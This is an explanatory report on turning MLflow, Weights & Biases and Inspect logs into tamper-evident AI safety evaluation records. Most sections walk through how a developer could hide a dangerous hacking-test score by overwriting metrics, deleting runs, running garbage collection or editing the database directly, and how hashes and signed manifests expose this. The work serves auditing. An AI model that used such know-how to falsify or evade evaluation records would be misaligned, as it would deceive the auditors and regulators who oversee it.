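# Turning machine-learning experiment tracking into verifiable safety records

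## What experiment trackers do, and why they might serve as safety records

An experiment tracker is software that stores the settings, results and files of machine-learning runs so that researchers can compare them later. A run is one execution of a training or evaluation program. Building a large model takes thousands of runs, many of which differ from each other by only a setting or two. Without a tracker, researchers tend to paste results into spreadsheets. If a developer also logs its safety tests in the tracker, it will also hold a dated history of what the developer tested, how, and with what result.

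Outsiders see very little of that history. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 50 hacking tasks, finds that it solves 6, and announces that this is below the 10 at which it would call the model dangerous. A regulator or customer usually has only the announcement, and can't tell from it whether the developer ran the test once or nine times, or whether someone dropped a worse result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, that most outside evaluators get the same public access as ordinary users. They add that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

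Even the details that developers do publish can be hard to use. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, gives the example of reports that place a model "above human average" without saying which humans. Developers also don't necessarily commit to letting anyone repeat the work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic's framework 90% for sharing results with relevant stakeholders and 50% for replication by third parties, because Anthropic promised to publish key materials but did not require outsiders to reproduce the results.

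*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a range of what developers can disclose, from bare assertions about internal evaluation runs to full internal reports and transcripts. A transcript is the full record of what a model was given and what it did during an evaluation, so an evaluator can use it to check a reported score and spot a bad method. It can also leak hazardous details, such as information about particular pathogens or weak safeguards. A transcript handed over months later still comes from the developer, so the recipient has to trust that it is the original and that the developer has not left out less flattering ones. A trustworthy tracker history could reduce how much of this the recipient has to take on faith.

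### One evaluation run in a tracker

MLflow is an open-source tracker with public documentation. In MLflow, the test of 50 hacking tasks would look roughly like this:

```python
with mlflow.start_run():
    mlflow.log_param("model", "checkpoint-41")
    mlflow.log_param("attempts_per_task", "1")
    mlflow.set_tag("operator", "j.smith")
    # ... the model attempts the 50 tasks here ...
    mlflow.log_metric("tasks_solved", 6)
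    mlflow.log_artifact("transcripts.jsonl")
```

The first line opens a run and gives it its own identifier and start time. Parameters are the settings the researcher chose, and a tag is a free-form label. A metric is always a number. A program can log the same metric many times in one run, and MLflow keeps every value so that researchers can plot them as a curve. An artifact is a file attached to the run, in this case the transcripts. MLflow closes the run at the end of the block, even if the program stopped on an error. According to MLflow's documentation, researchers who train with a common library can replace most of these lines with a single call to automatic logging, which captures the usual settings and scores.

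MLflow keeps small structured items in a database, as its *Backend Stores* page describes, and files too large for the database in a separate store, as its *Architecture Overview* describes.

| Item | In the example | Where MLflow keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier, start and end times | created by MLflow | database |
| Parameters | model version, attempts per task | database |
| Tags | name of the operator | database |
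| Metrics | 6 tasks solved | database |
| Artifacts | transcript file | artifact store |

On a single machine, MLflow's database is by default one SQLite file, mlflow.db, in the folder where the researcher started the program. Earlier versions wrote the same information to a folder of local files, which MLflow still supports but no longer develops. Teams generally run a tracking server, which accepts entries from many machines and passes them to a shared database and cloud storage.

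Experiment trackers store a score in one place and the transcripts behind it in another, sometimes under different owners. AWS's *Accelerate generative AI development using managed MLflow on Amazon SageMaker AI* explains that in the managed version of MLflow sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS keeps the metadata in its own service account while customers keep the artifacts in theirs. The artifact's address links the score to the transcripts, but that address stays the same when somebody replaces the file stored there.

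### What frontier developers run

Most of the public evidence comes from companies that sell trackers. The best-documented case is OpenAI, which agreed in December 2025 to buy Neptune, a Polish maker of tracking software. OpenAI (2025) said the two had worked together on tools to "compare thousands of runs" and that it would integrate them deeply into its training systems. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI had already used Neptune for more than a year and meant to keep the tools for itself. Neptune closed its service to everyone else in March 2026 and, according to its *Service shutdown overview*, permanently deleted the data stored there.

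The purchase is good evidence that a frontier laboratory keeps much of its run history in a tracker. It is weaker evidence that the laboratory keeps its safety tests there, since neither company mentioned them in announcing the deal. In *We are joining OpenAI*, Neptune's founder, Niedźwiedź (2025), approvingly quotes an OpenAI researcher who called Neptune "a metrics dashboard company". A dashboard for watching training is a fairly different product from an archive.

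Weights & Biases, probably the best-known commercial tracker, lists OpenAI and Meta among its users, though these are vendor claims. Its *Emergent Foundation Model Program* page carries an undated quotation from Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, saying that OpenAI uses the tracker for "pretty much all of our model training", alongside a quotation from an engineer at Facebook AI Research. Welinder's statement seems inconsistent with OpenAI's later reliance on Neptune, unless OpenAI switched trackers or used both. *CoreWeave acquisition of Weights and Biases*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk on the company's sale to the cloud provider CoreWeave, repeats the claim that more than 30 builders of foundation models rely on Weights & Biases as their "system of record". CoreWeave's *Celebrating the One Billion Runs Milestone on Weights & Biases* adds that one foundation-scale effort can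 log hundreds of thousands of experiments in a year. If that is roughly right, documenting these runs by hand would be impractical.

Much less is public about the systems that developers build for themselves. Google DeepMind has released an open-source version of XManager, its tool for launching and organising experiments, and DeepMind's *A framework for managing machine learning experiments* shows XManager saving each experiment's metadata to a database. DeepMind's slides also show jobs going to Borg, Google's internal cluster system. For Anthropic, the public evidence comes from job adverts. The company has advertised for one engineer to lead work on its evaluation platform and another to maintain its "core artifact systems", and it lists experiment tracking among the useful experience for a third role. An outsider can learn from these adverts that the systems exist, but not who can edit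 an entry or how long the company keeps it, both of which would matter for a safety record.

### Hashes, signatures and chains

Most proposals for making such records trustworthy rest on a few cryptographic tools.

A hash is a short value computed from data. Its length is the same however large the data are, and in practice it changes if the data change. Under SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If the tracker stored a transcript file's hash next to the file's address, an auditor could detect a swapped file by computing the hash again and comparing the two.

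A digital signature is a value that shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved a specific piece of data. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If J. Smith signs the entry "tasks solved: 6" and a colleague later changes the 6 to a 5, the check fails. However, a signature does not show that the entry is true. If the model had solved 16 tasks and Smith had logged 6, her signature would still pass the check.

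A hash chain is a sequence of records in which each contains the hash of the one before it. If someone rewrites Monday's record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in Tuesday's. Someone who controls the entire chain can repair the mismatch by recomputing every later record. To prevent that, the developer can place a recent hash somewhere it cannot alter alone, a practice called anchoring. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes under a single top value, does a similar job for large batches of records. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small Python library that writes the steps of an AI-assisted workflow into one append-only, hash-chained ledger.

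Changes to a tamper-evident record can be detected, while immutable storage prevents changes and deletions for a set period. A hash-chained file on Smith's laptop is tamper-evident because, if she edits Monday's line, an auditor who holds Wednesday's hash will notice. Immutable storage would have stopped her from editing the stored copy, but it would have preserved a false line if she had made the edit before uploading.

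### Whether to build on trackers

The strongest practical reason to start from trackers is that they capture data at the source. *Addressing Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a project in which MLflow logged common settings and scores automatically, and a remote server could gather records that would otherwise be scattered across devices. The team also logged its models' energy use, which MLflow does not measure itself, so adding a field for safety purposes looks feasible. With a separate compliance log, somebody would have to copy the figures across afterwards, and people make mistakes and leave things out when they do that. Researchers also already log their runs because they want to see the training curves, whether or not anyone audits them.

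The history is machine-readable too. An auditor with access could query a tracker for every run on a given model version and compare the scores with the published one. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar check in their four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they give. At the second level, auditors receive samples of training and testing logs and reproduce some of the company's evaluations, which can expose cherry-picked results. They still have to assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not deceiving them. The third level calls for detailed logs with cryptographic provenance, and the fourth for tamper-evident logging across the company's infrastructure. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged the fourth level infeasible. Signing and chaining tracker records would be a far smaller undertaking. It would give a second-level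 auditor better grounds to believe that the sampled logs are original, but would do little about runs that were never recorded in the tracker.

Vendors already market trackers as auditable. An entry titled *Weights & Biases* in the UK government's portfolio of AI assurance techniques advertises "auditable" workflows and full auditing of actions on model versions in the product's registry. But according to Weights & Biases' *About us* page, customers can "curate and delete data from the system at any time". This is convenient for a researcher clearing out failed experiments, but it is a serious defect in a safety record.

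The objection behind this example is that trackers exist for comparison. *Machine Learning Experiment Management Tools* (2024), an empirical study of the category, describes operations for comparing iterations of an experiment and answering questions about its files. Small design choices follow from that purpose. MLflow lets a program supply its own timestamp for a metric, and accepts step numbers out of order or with gaps. This is harmless on a plot, but it means an auditor can't infer anything from a gap in the numbering. Nakrani, who is presenting an alternative, similarly complains that monitoring and governance tools serve the engineer who operates a system, not the reviewer who must trace one conclusion to its evidence.

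Trackers also leave things out. *From Data to Decision* (2025) finds that MLflow, Weights & Biases and Comet, another commercial tracker, have limited ability to track how a dataset changed, so they can miss errors such as test questions leaking into training data. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that, beyond parameters, metrics and artifacts, scientific work needs a layer that records how inputs, transformations, models and outputs relate. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) sets a demanding standard for experiments that AI agents carry out. It asks for a record of every proposed attempt, including crashes and invalid proposals, with each attempt linked to its configuration, run, metric and the decision that followed. An ordinary tracker supplies some of those links but has no entry for an attempt that failed before the program opened a run.

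Custody is a harder problem than any of these. The developer whose claims are in question normally administers the tracker, and its staff hold the database passwords. Intruders are also a concern, because Brundage and colleagues list experiment tracking among the internal systems that a company may leave comparatively exposed even when it defends its public product well. A purpose-built safety log on the developer's own servers would have the same weakness, so custody is a weak argument against trackers in particular. The tracker can still capture the data, but the proof should be kept elsewhere, using signatures and anchored hashes that let an outsider check the data without trusting the database.

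Whether that is worth doing depends on how much it costs to build and maintain, how much of researchers' time it takes, and how much work it drives off the official tracker. The money would go to software that signs and stores records for perhaps hundreds of thousands of runs a year, and to the people who keep it working. Researchers would lose time filling in extra fields and waiting for runs that stall when the signing service is down. They may also keep their most sensitive experiments and evaluations off the tracker if recording them is a nuisance or if a permanent record could embarrass them. In MLflow, this takes only a change to one environment variable, which controls whether a run is logged to the team's server or to a file on the researcher's own machine.

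## How tracker records can be changed or lost

Suppose the model solved 16 of the 50 hacking tasks in the test, above the 10 at which the developer would call it dangerous, and J. Smith wants the tracker to show 6. How easily she can do this depends on which entry she tries to change and whether she uses the tracker or bypasses it.

### MLflow's rules for writing

Programs send commands to an MLflow server through its REST API, which has a separate web address for each command. According to MLflow's *REST API* documentation, metrics, parameters and tags each follow a different rule.

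MLflow keeps every value of a metric and never overwrites one. Smith therefore can't replace the 16, but she can log a 6 after it, and nothing in the documentation requires the run to be still open. The standard command for fetching a run returns only the value with the latest timestamp, so anyone who uses it will see 6. The 16 survives in the metric's history, which a separate command returns, and an auditor should always ask for that history. (If two values share the latest timestamp, MLflow returns the larger one. That errs on the side of caution for a count of solved hacking tasks, and the other way for a count of refused requests.)

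Programs supply their own timestamps, so Smith could date the 6 one second after the 16 to make it look like a correction made during the test. The program also supplies the run's start time, and a later command can change the end time, name and status. Someone could create a run today, give it a start time from last March and mark it as finished. Teams that move their history from another tracker legitimately need these options to keep the original dates.

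MLflow protects parameters best. Once a program has logged a parameter, MLflow returns an error if anyone tries to change its value. A team could use this by also logging the final score, or the hash of the transcript file, as a parameter. That would take one extra line of code and stop a casual edit, but Smith could still create a second run with the parameters she prefers and delete the original.

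Anyone who can write to a run can overwrite or delete its tags, even after the run has finished, and MLflow's documentation lists no command for recovering the old values. In the example, the operator's name is a tag. MLflow's own record of who launched a run is also a tag, mlflow.user, which replaced an older field, so the records of who was responsible are among the easiest to change. Databricks, which created MLflow and sells a hosted version, documents the same three rules in *Log Batch*.

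Some losses are accidental. A program can send up to 1,000 entries in one request, and if the server fails partway through, it may keep only some of them. The server returns an error, but a program that ignores it will leave the run's record incomplete, for example with settings but no score.

### Deleting and restoring runs

Smith could delete the whole run instead of hiding the 16 behind a newer value, then repeat the test until she gets a lower score. MLflow's ordinary delete command only marks the run for deletion. The blogger claudia explains in *Mlflow Deletion Explained* that MLflow changes the lifecycle_stage field in the database from "active" to "deleted" and leaves the entries and files in place. A restore command reverses this and brings back the metrics, parameters and tags.

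A run in this state is still easy to miss because MLflow's search command returns only active runs unless the caller asks for deleted runs or all runs. An auditor who counts the runs on a model version with a default search would not see the one Smith had deleted.

Permanent removal takes a second command, mlflow gc, where "gc" stands for garbage collection. MLflow's *Command-Line Interface* gives examples like these:

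```
mlflow gc --older-than 30d
mlflow gc --run-ids 'run1,run2,run3'
```

The first line permanently removes every run that has been in the deleted state for more than 30 days. The second removes the named runs if someone has already marked them as deleted. MLflow erases the parameters, metrics and tags from the database and the files from the artifact store. It doesn't check whether a user has pinned the run, whether the run has a tag such as "safety-evaluation: keep", or whether the model it produced is in the company's model registry.

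MLflow's documentation describes the command's option for naming particular runs as selective, but according to claudia, the command still removes everything else marked as deleted. Anyone relying on it to spare particular runs should probably test it on a copy first.

After garbage collection, the tracker retains very little evidence that the run existed. Databricks' *Restore Run* specifies the same error, RESOURCE_DOES_NOT_EXIST, for a permanently deleted run and for one that never existed. An auditor who has an old run identifier from an email can't tell from this error whether the developer destroyed the run or the identifier was wrong. If the server is set up to pass files through to storage and an administrator runs garbage collection without the server's address, MLflow deletes the run's entry but can't find its files and leaves them behind. A stray folder of transcripts in cloud storage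 might then be the only sign of the missing run.

Teams also delete runs for ordinary reasons, such as the cost of storage. MLflow recommends a scheduled job to empty the trash folder where its older file-based store keeps deleted experiments, and claudia regularly runs garbage collection with a 30-day window. Databricks keeps deleted runs for 30 days in its hosted version of MLflow, and its *Delete Runs* page documents a command that bulk-deletes an experiment's runs that started before a given date. An auditor who learns that a developer deleted 4,000 runs therefore learns almost nothing about the developer's honesty. A developer that wants its run history to count in its favor would have to exempt evaluation runs from the clean-up, and MLflow's clean-up command has no setting for that.

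### Going around the tracker

All of these rules apply to people who use MLflow's own commands. The entries themselves are rows in a database, and anyone with the database password can edit the rows. The REST API would refuse to change the number of attempts per task in Smith's run from 9 to 1, because it is a parameter. An administrator can change it with one statement in SQL, the standard language for databases:

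```sql
UPDATE params SET value = '1'
WHERE key = 'attempts_per_task' AND run_uuid = 'a1b2c3';
```

If someone changes a value directly in the database, MLflow will display the new value as if it had been there from the start. The same method can alter the supposedly permanent metric history. It can also delete a single run without affecting the others, and claudia suggests it for that purpose. If the team uses a single SQLite file on a researcher's machine, there is no password, and the researcher can edit the file with free software. The older file-based store keeps each run in a folder, which the researcher can change with a text editor.

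Transcripts are equally vulnerable, because anyone who can write to the cloud storage can upload an edited file under the same name. MLflow lets a program attach a dataset's digest (its hash) to a metric, which would help show which test questions a score came from. However, the program that logs the metric also supplies the digest, so recording it in MLflow doesn't prove that it is correct.

Whether such an edit leaves a trace depends on systems outside the tracker. The database may keep its own log of statements, the cloud provider may keep old versions of files, and last week's backup would still hold the 9. These records are useful to an investigator, but they may expire within weeks, and the developer's infrastructure staff usually control them too. Plugins that sign MLflow runs as they finish can make later edits detectable, whereas MLflow's own rules can't reveal edits by an administrator.

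Honest administrators can also damage the record. Upgrading MLflow sometimes requires restructuring the database, and this change is not guaranteed to be transactional, so a failure halfway through could leave the database partly changed. MLflow's developers advise backing it up first. Administrators can also use a command to move experiments between workspaces, which are separate areas for different teams. An auditor with access to only the original workspace would see a moved experiment disappear, though nobody had deleted it.

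### Weights & Biases and its audit log

Unlike MLflow, Weights & Biases (W&B) has an audit log, a separate list of what users did in the tracker. Users can still edit and delete runs, though they can restore deleted runs from a trash. Artifacts are better protected because W&B keeps them as numbered versions and computes a digest of each version's contents. For example, uploading a changed transcript file creates version 1 alongside version 0.

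The question for a safety record is how much of this activity the audit log would let an outsider reconstruct. W&B's *Track user activity with audit logs* contains the full list of actions and fields. Among the 29 actions are updating a run, deleting a run, stopping a run, updating or deleting a batch of runs, and restoring a batch from the trash. If Smith edited her run, the entry would look roughly like this (the values are invented):

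```json
{"timestamp": "2026-03-09T17:42:10Z",
 "action": "run:update",
 "actor_email": "j.smith@example.com",
 "actor_ip": "203.0.113.7",
 "project_name": "hacking-evaluations",
 "response_code": 200}
```

An auditor learns from this entry that Smith updated a run in that project at 17:42. The log has no field for the old value or the new one, and W&B defines the action only as "Run is updated", so Smith may have fixed a typo in the run's name or changed a 16 to a 6. The log has fields for the identifiers of artifacts, projects, reports, teams and users, but not runs, so if the project holds 300 runs, the entry does not show which one Smith changed. The log also has no field for the number of runs deleted in a batch.

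The list also has no action for creating a run. This is a serious gap, because a log of creations would have given auditors something to count. If it showed nine new runs in the project and the project now held one, the developer would have to explain the other eight. With deletions alone, an auditor can see that something has gone but can't work out how many runs there were to begin with. (A run that Smith never logged to W&B would escape both lists.)

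The log is much more useful for checking artifacts. It records when a user creates, reads or deletes an artifact, and an entry can include the artifact's full name and digest. If Smith uploaded the transcripts as an artifact in March and the developer hands a regulator a transcript file in September, the regulator could compare the file's digest with the one in the March entry. A team using W&B would therefore be better off putting the scores in a file next to the transcripts and uploading both as one artifact than relying on the score shown in the run.

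W&B copies the log to the customer's storage every ten minutes if the customer runs the software on its own servers, or rents a dedicated installation and supplies its own storage. These copies leave out email addresses and project names, which an administrator can get only by fetching the log through the API. On the shared cloud, only customers on the Enterprise plan can get the log, and only through the API.

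A single request on the shared cloud returns at most seven days of audit log entries, and a request without dates returns only the current day's. An administrator can retrieve older entries by setting an earlier start date and fetching one week at a time. The shared cloud collects no audit log for public projects, so a developer that makes an evaluation project public for outsiders to inspect gets no audit log for it.

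W&B does not promise to keep audit logs for any particular period. It advises customers who need a set period to transfer the logs regularly to their own long-term storage. It says customers under HIPAA, the American law on health records, must keep audit logs for at least six years where nobody inside or outside the company can change or delete them. Customers with their own storage have to set up that protection themselves. W&B describes no equivalent rule for safety evaluations, but the HIPAA standard would be a reasonable model for one.

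When a developer runs W&B on its own servers, its staff also administer the log and its storage. On the shared cloud, W&B holds the log, and the customer's administrators can fetch entries but have no documented command for changing them. The shared cloud may well be the better option for this purpose if W&B stays in business and keeps the data, although it is weaker in most other respects.

### The Neptune shutdown

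That condition became important to Neptune's customers on 3 December 2025, when OpenAI announced that it would buy the company. Neptune (2025) told them the same day that its hosted service would close after a transition of about three months. It first gave the closing date as 4 March 2026, then changed it two days later to 5 March. According to TechInformed, Neptune's reference customers included Samsung, Roche and HP.

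Customers had until the closing date to export their data. Neptune supplied an export tool and published guides for loading the results into half a dozen other trackers, the last of which it added on 17 February. It also published advice on speeding up slow exports. It did not document how to export model registries from the older version of its product until 11 February. Neptune said it would not pass customers' content to OpenAI and would irreversibly delete whatever remained on its servers, starting at 10 am Pacific time on 5 March.

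The service closed at 12:00 UTC on 6 March, 18 hours later than planned. According to the *Service shutdown overview*, the closure removed runs, parameters, metrics, logs, files, dashboards and reports. Researchers with unsent results on their own machines could no longer upload them.

For customers who ran the software on their own servers, Neptune's account managers negotiated the transition case by case. Support ended on 8 March, and Neptune deleted the installation files from its public storage the same day. According to Neptune's *Self-hosted deployments*, installations that were already running could continue for as long as the licence key remained valid. These customers kept their history, but Neptune would no longer fix the software.

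Neptune's closure was fairly orderly by the standards of the software business, and customers who acted in time should have kept their results. But an export is a weaker safety record than the original, because it sits on the developer's own disks, where staff can edit it. Suppose a developer tested a model in 2024, logged the results to Neptune, and exported them in February 2026. Before March, an auditor could have logged in to Neptune and compared the export with the original. Now, unless somebody gave an outside party a hash of the files before the closure, there is nothing to compare them with, and even an honest developer might be unable to prove that they are unaltered.

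Questions about a model can arise long after its release, so its safety record may have to last for years after the tracker's vendor has closed. Developers who rely on a hosted tracker would need to keep a second copy with someone else from the start, because three months' notice is enough time to move the data, but a copy made then would not make the older entries trustworthy.

### Security flaws

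Outsiders can sometimes alter the record too. MLflow doesn't require a login unless an administrator turns that feature on, and many teams rely on the company network to keep strangers out. One flaw let attackers bypass that protection. According to *CVE-2025-14279 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a malicious website could send commands to an MLflow server through a visitor's browser, allowing the attacker to read, change and delete experiments. *CVE-2025-14279* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the flaw as high severity and lists version 3.5.0 as the fix.

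Turning on the login feature would not have fully protected the records. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-15381* (2026) describes a flaw in that feature that let any user with an account read an experiment's traces, which are step-by-step records of what a language model did, and attach assessments to them. This worked even if an administrator had given the user no permissions on the experiment. If a team stored its grades of dangerous answers as assessments, an employee with no role in the evaluation could have added their own. The security company Pentest-Tools lists two further flaws that concern logins. One, listed under *MLflow Tracking Server* and dated October 2025, let attackers without an account run their own code on the server. The other, listed under *MLflow < 3.10.0* and dated May 2026, let them bypass the login on some of the server's addresses.

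Attackers have exploited at least one MLflow flaw. In August 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers were making MLflow servers send requests to internal systems that outsiders couldn't reach, and collecting passwords and other secrets from the replies. The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed the attacks and added the flaw to its list of those in active use, according to *CISA、MLflowの重大な脆弱性 CVE-2026-64849のサイバー攻撃 悪用を確認 CVSS 9.3、クラウド認証情報流出の恐れ* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report that advised updating to version 3.15.0. That version also had a flaw that let attackers read files on the server, according to *MLflow 3.10.0-3.16.1* (Pentest-Tools).

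The reported attacks targeted credentials rather than test results, and criminals have no obvious reason to care about evaluation scores. But a stolen cloud password might open the storage that holds the transcripts, and anyone who used it would look like a legitimate user in the logs. A known flaw also helps a dishonest developer. If a run disappears from a server that was vulnerable at the time, the developer can blame an intruder, and neither side can prove from the tracker alone what happened.

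The table shows who can make each kind of change and what remains afterwards. "Writer" means anyone the server allows to log to the run. On an MLflow server without logins, that includes anyone who can reach the server.

| Change | Who can make it | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|
| Log a newer metric value over an old one (MLflow) | Writer | The old value stays in the metric's history, but with timestamps that the writer chose |
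| Change a parameter (MLflow) | Nobody through the API | Not applicable |
| Overwrite or delete a tag (MLflow) | Writer | None in MLflow |
| Change a run's name, status or end time (MLflow) | Writer | None in MLflow |
| Mark a run as deleted (MLflow) | Writer | The whole run, hidden from default searches until somebody removes it permanently |
| Remove a run permanently (MLflow) | Administrator with access to the database | None in MLflow, though stray files or backups may survive |
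| Edit the database or file store directly (MLflow) | Anyone with write access to it | None in MLflow, though database logs or backups may show it |
| Replace a transcript file in storage (MLflow) | Anyone with write access to the storage | None in MLflow, unless the team logged the file's hash |
| Update or delete a run (W&B) | User with permission | An audit log entry with the user, time and project, but not the run or the values |
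| Delete an artifact (W&B) | User with permission | An audit log entry that can include the artifact's name and digest |
| Delete stored copies of the audit log (W&B) | Administrator of the customer's storage | None, unless the customer has made the storage immutable |
| Close a hosted tracker and delete its data | Vendor | Only what customers exported |
| Change or delete experiments through a security flaw | Intruder | Often the same as for a legitimate user, and less if the intruder controls the server |

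## What a safety evaluation record must contain

The information a safety record must contain depends on the claim an outsider wants to check. A typical claim is "model M scored below threshold T on test E before release". In the hacking example, M is the model J. Smith tested, T is 10 solved tasks, E is the set of 50 tasks, and the developer announced a score of 6. The table lists the fields an auditor would need to check each part of the claim.

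| Part of the claim | Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | Hash of the weights | The developer tests one version and releases another |
| Model M | System prompt and safeguards in force | A filter blocks the model's answers, and the low score looks like a lack of skill |
| Scored | Sampling settings | A limit on answer length cuts the model off before it finishes |
| Scored | Attempts per task, and the rule for combining them | One attempt looks the same as ten |
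| Scored | Tools and computing time allowed | The model fails because it had no terminal or ran out of time |
| Scored | Full transcripts | Nobody can check the grading or see why the model failed |
| Scored | Raw and final scores | A corrected score looks like the original result |
| Scored | Exclusions, with reasons | The developer drops tasks that the model solved |
| Below threshold T | The threshold, and when the developer set it | The developer raises the threshold after seeing the score |
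| On test E | Version of the test | Somebody swaps easy tasks for harder ones |
| On test E | Version of the grader | A stricter grader turns successes into failures |
| Before release | Times of the run and of the release | A test run after the launch looks like one run before it |
| The whole claim | Operator | An auditor has nobody to question |

The number of attempts allowed per task can determine whether the same model scores above or below the threshold of 10. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, it will solve 2.5 of the 50 tasks on average. With ten attempts, if one success is enough, its chance of solving each task rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and it will solve 20 on average.

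Safeguards can have an equally large effect. A developer measuring what the model can do will usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests, while a developer testing the finished product will leave them on. Both tests are legitimate, but only the first provides much evidence of what would happen if someone got around the filters. If the record doesn't state which safeguards were running, the transcripts may still show it. If the model declined to help in most of the 44 failed attempts, the score of 6 provides very little evidence about its hacking skills.

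When the grader is a language model, it needs as much documentation as the model being tested, because it has its own weights, prompt and settings. Full transcripts help because an auditor who distrusts the grader can grade them again. The threshold may also need supporting data. If it is "above human average", a phrase that *STREAM (ChemBio)* criticised, the record should describe the humans and include their scores. The threshold should also be set before the run, and declaring tests in advance can help to prove that it was.

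### Tying a score to particular weights

In the example MLflow run, only a label, "checkpoint-41", identified the model. A label can point to different weights on different days, so the record needs a value computed from the weights.

A large model's weights usually fill many files. The model's folder also holds a configuration file and a tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the model processes. Changing any of these files can change how the model behaves. The developer can identify the whole folder by hashing every file and listing the results in a manifest, which might look like this (the values are invented and shortened):

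```
config.json               9b1f04...
tokenizer.json            4c02d7...
weights-00001-of-00002    e7a89c...
weights-00002-of-00002    15dd3e...
```

The developer then signs the manifest. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, maintains model-signing software that works this way. Anyone who receives the folder can hash the files again, compare the hashes with those in the manifest, and check the signature. If someone has swapped one of the weight files, the comparison shows which one.

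The manifest is a small file with a hash of its own, so Smith's program can identify all of the weights with one extra line:

```python
mlflow.log_param("weights_manifest_sha256", manifest_hash)
```

Logging the hash as a parameter protects it from casual edits, but it could still be the wrong hash. If Smith pastes it in from a release document, she could log the hash of checkpoint 44 while testing checkpoint 41. The program that loads the weights should therefore compute the hashes as it reads the files. A dishonest developer could still alter that program, so an auditor would also want to rerun some of the tasks on weights that match the manifest and check whether the scores are similar.

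The system that deploys the model should also produce a manifest. If the two manifests match, the developer released the files that the record names. The developer should have to explain any mismatch, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the files were swapped, because saving the same numbers in a different file format also changes the hashes.

### When the tested and released models differ

Quite often the two manifests won't match, or the tester can't compute one at all.

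An outside tester usually sends requests to a named model on the developer's servers and never sees the weights. The developer's own staff may work the same way. The tester can record the name, the time and any version number the server returns, but the developer can change the weights behind a name without telling anyone. The server could reveal such changes by including the manifest's hash in a signed statement with each response. With less work, the developer could instead keep a signed log of which weights it served under each name and when. In either case, the tester relies on the developer's serving system to report the weights correctly.

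Developers often keep training a model after they have tested it. If Smith tested checkpoint 41 and the company released checkpoint 44, the score is for checkpoint 41, and reporting it as the released model's score is false. The developer can test checkpoint 44, or record what training took place in between and argue that it could not have made the model much better at hacking. That argument may be reasonable if the extra training made a small change in tone, but it is weak if the training involved code. The record should label it as an argument so that readers don't mistake it for a test result.

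**Quantised weights.** Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which makes a model cheaper to run. It also changes the files' hashes and may slightly change the model's behaviour. The developer should record the hashes of both versions, the conversion program and its settings. If the conversion gives the same output every time, an auditor can repeat it and check that the result matches the released files. A match proves where the quantised model came from, but only rerunning some of the tasks gives direct evidence that it scores about the same.

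The system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Changing it does not change the weights or their hashes, so an auditor who checked only the weights would miss it. To cover this, the developer can add a second manifest that lists the hash of the weights manifest, the hash of the system prompt and the version of each filter.

These manifests would also help auditors notice when a finding may be out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because AI systems change constantly. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. With a manifest, software can compare the hash of the system in service with the one in the finding and flag the finding for review if they differ. Developers may change prompts so often that most of these alerts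 would be trivial, so somebody would have to decide which changes are large enough to matter.

### What Inspect records

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for running evaluations. Inspect's logs already contain many of the fields in the table. In Inspect, a whole test is called a "task" and each item in it is called a "sample", so the 50 hacking tasks would be 50 samples of one Inspect task. If the model attempted each one ten times, those would be ten "epochs".

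According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes one log for each task and by default saves it in a folder on the machine where the user started the program. A 2024 version of UK AISI's documentation lists the main parts of a log, including the test, the model, the time of creation, the settings, the overall results and the number of tokens used (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). For every sample, the log holds the input, the output, the correct answer and the score, so an auditor can recalculate the overall score from the individual ones.

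The log also has a status of "started", "success" or "error". A log that still has the status "started" a week later probably belongs to a test that crashed or that somebody stopped. An auditor should ask what the model had scored before the test ended, since a researcher who sees ten successes in the first 20 samples might stop the test to fix something.

The list of parts has no entry for a hash of the model's weights or for safeguards on the server. Inspect identifies the model by a name, such as "openai/gpt-4o-mini", so the developer has to add the hash.

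### How Inspect logs reach MLflow

Sinha's inspect-mlflow package copies Inspect's results into MLflow. Users install it and set two environment variables, and don't need to change their evaluation code, according to Sinha's *Tracking and Debugging AI Safety Evaluations with Inspect AI and MLflow*. The table shows where each item goes.

| In Inspect | In MLflow |
|---|---|
| One evaluation, which can include several tests | Parent run |
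| Each test | Child run under the parent |
| Model name, dataset, method of solving, generation settings | Parameters |
| Score on each sample | Successive values of a metric |
| Tokens used, number of model and tool calls | Metrics |
| Results for each sample, and the full log | Artifacts |
| Each step the model took | Trace, if the user has turned tracing on |
| Scores, a second time | Assessments attached to the traces |

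MLflow protects the settings better than the scores or the full log because the settings are parameters. The full log is the most useful item for an auditor, so Smith's team should record the log's hash as a parameter too.

The package misses some information because of when it collects data. It attaches the full log only at the end of each test, so if someone stops a test partway, MLflow may have the settings and some scores but no log. Inspect's local copy may be the better record in that case. According to *inspect-mlflow*, the package's documentation, the package also receives no second start signal when Inspect retries a sample that failed with an error, and it receives an end signal only when the sample succeeds or runs out of retries. Counting samples therefore doesn't show how many tries each one took.

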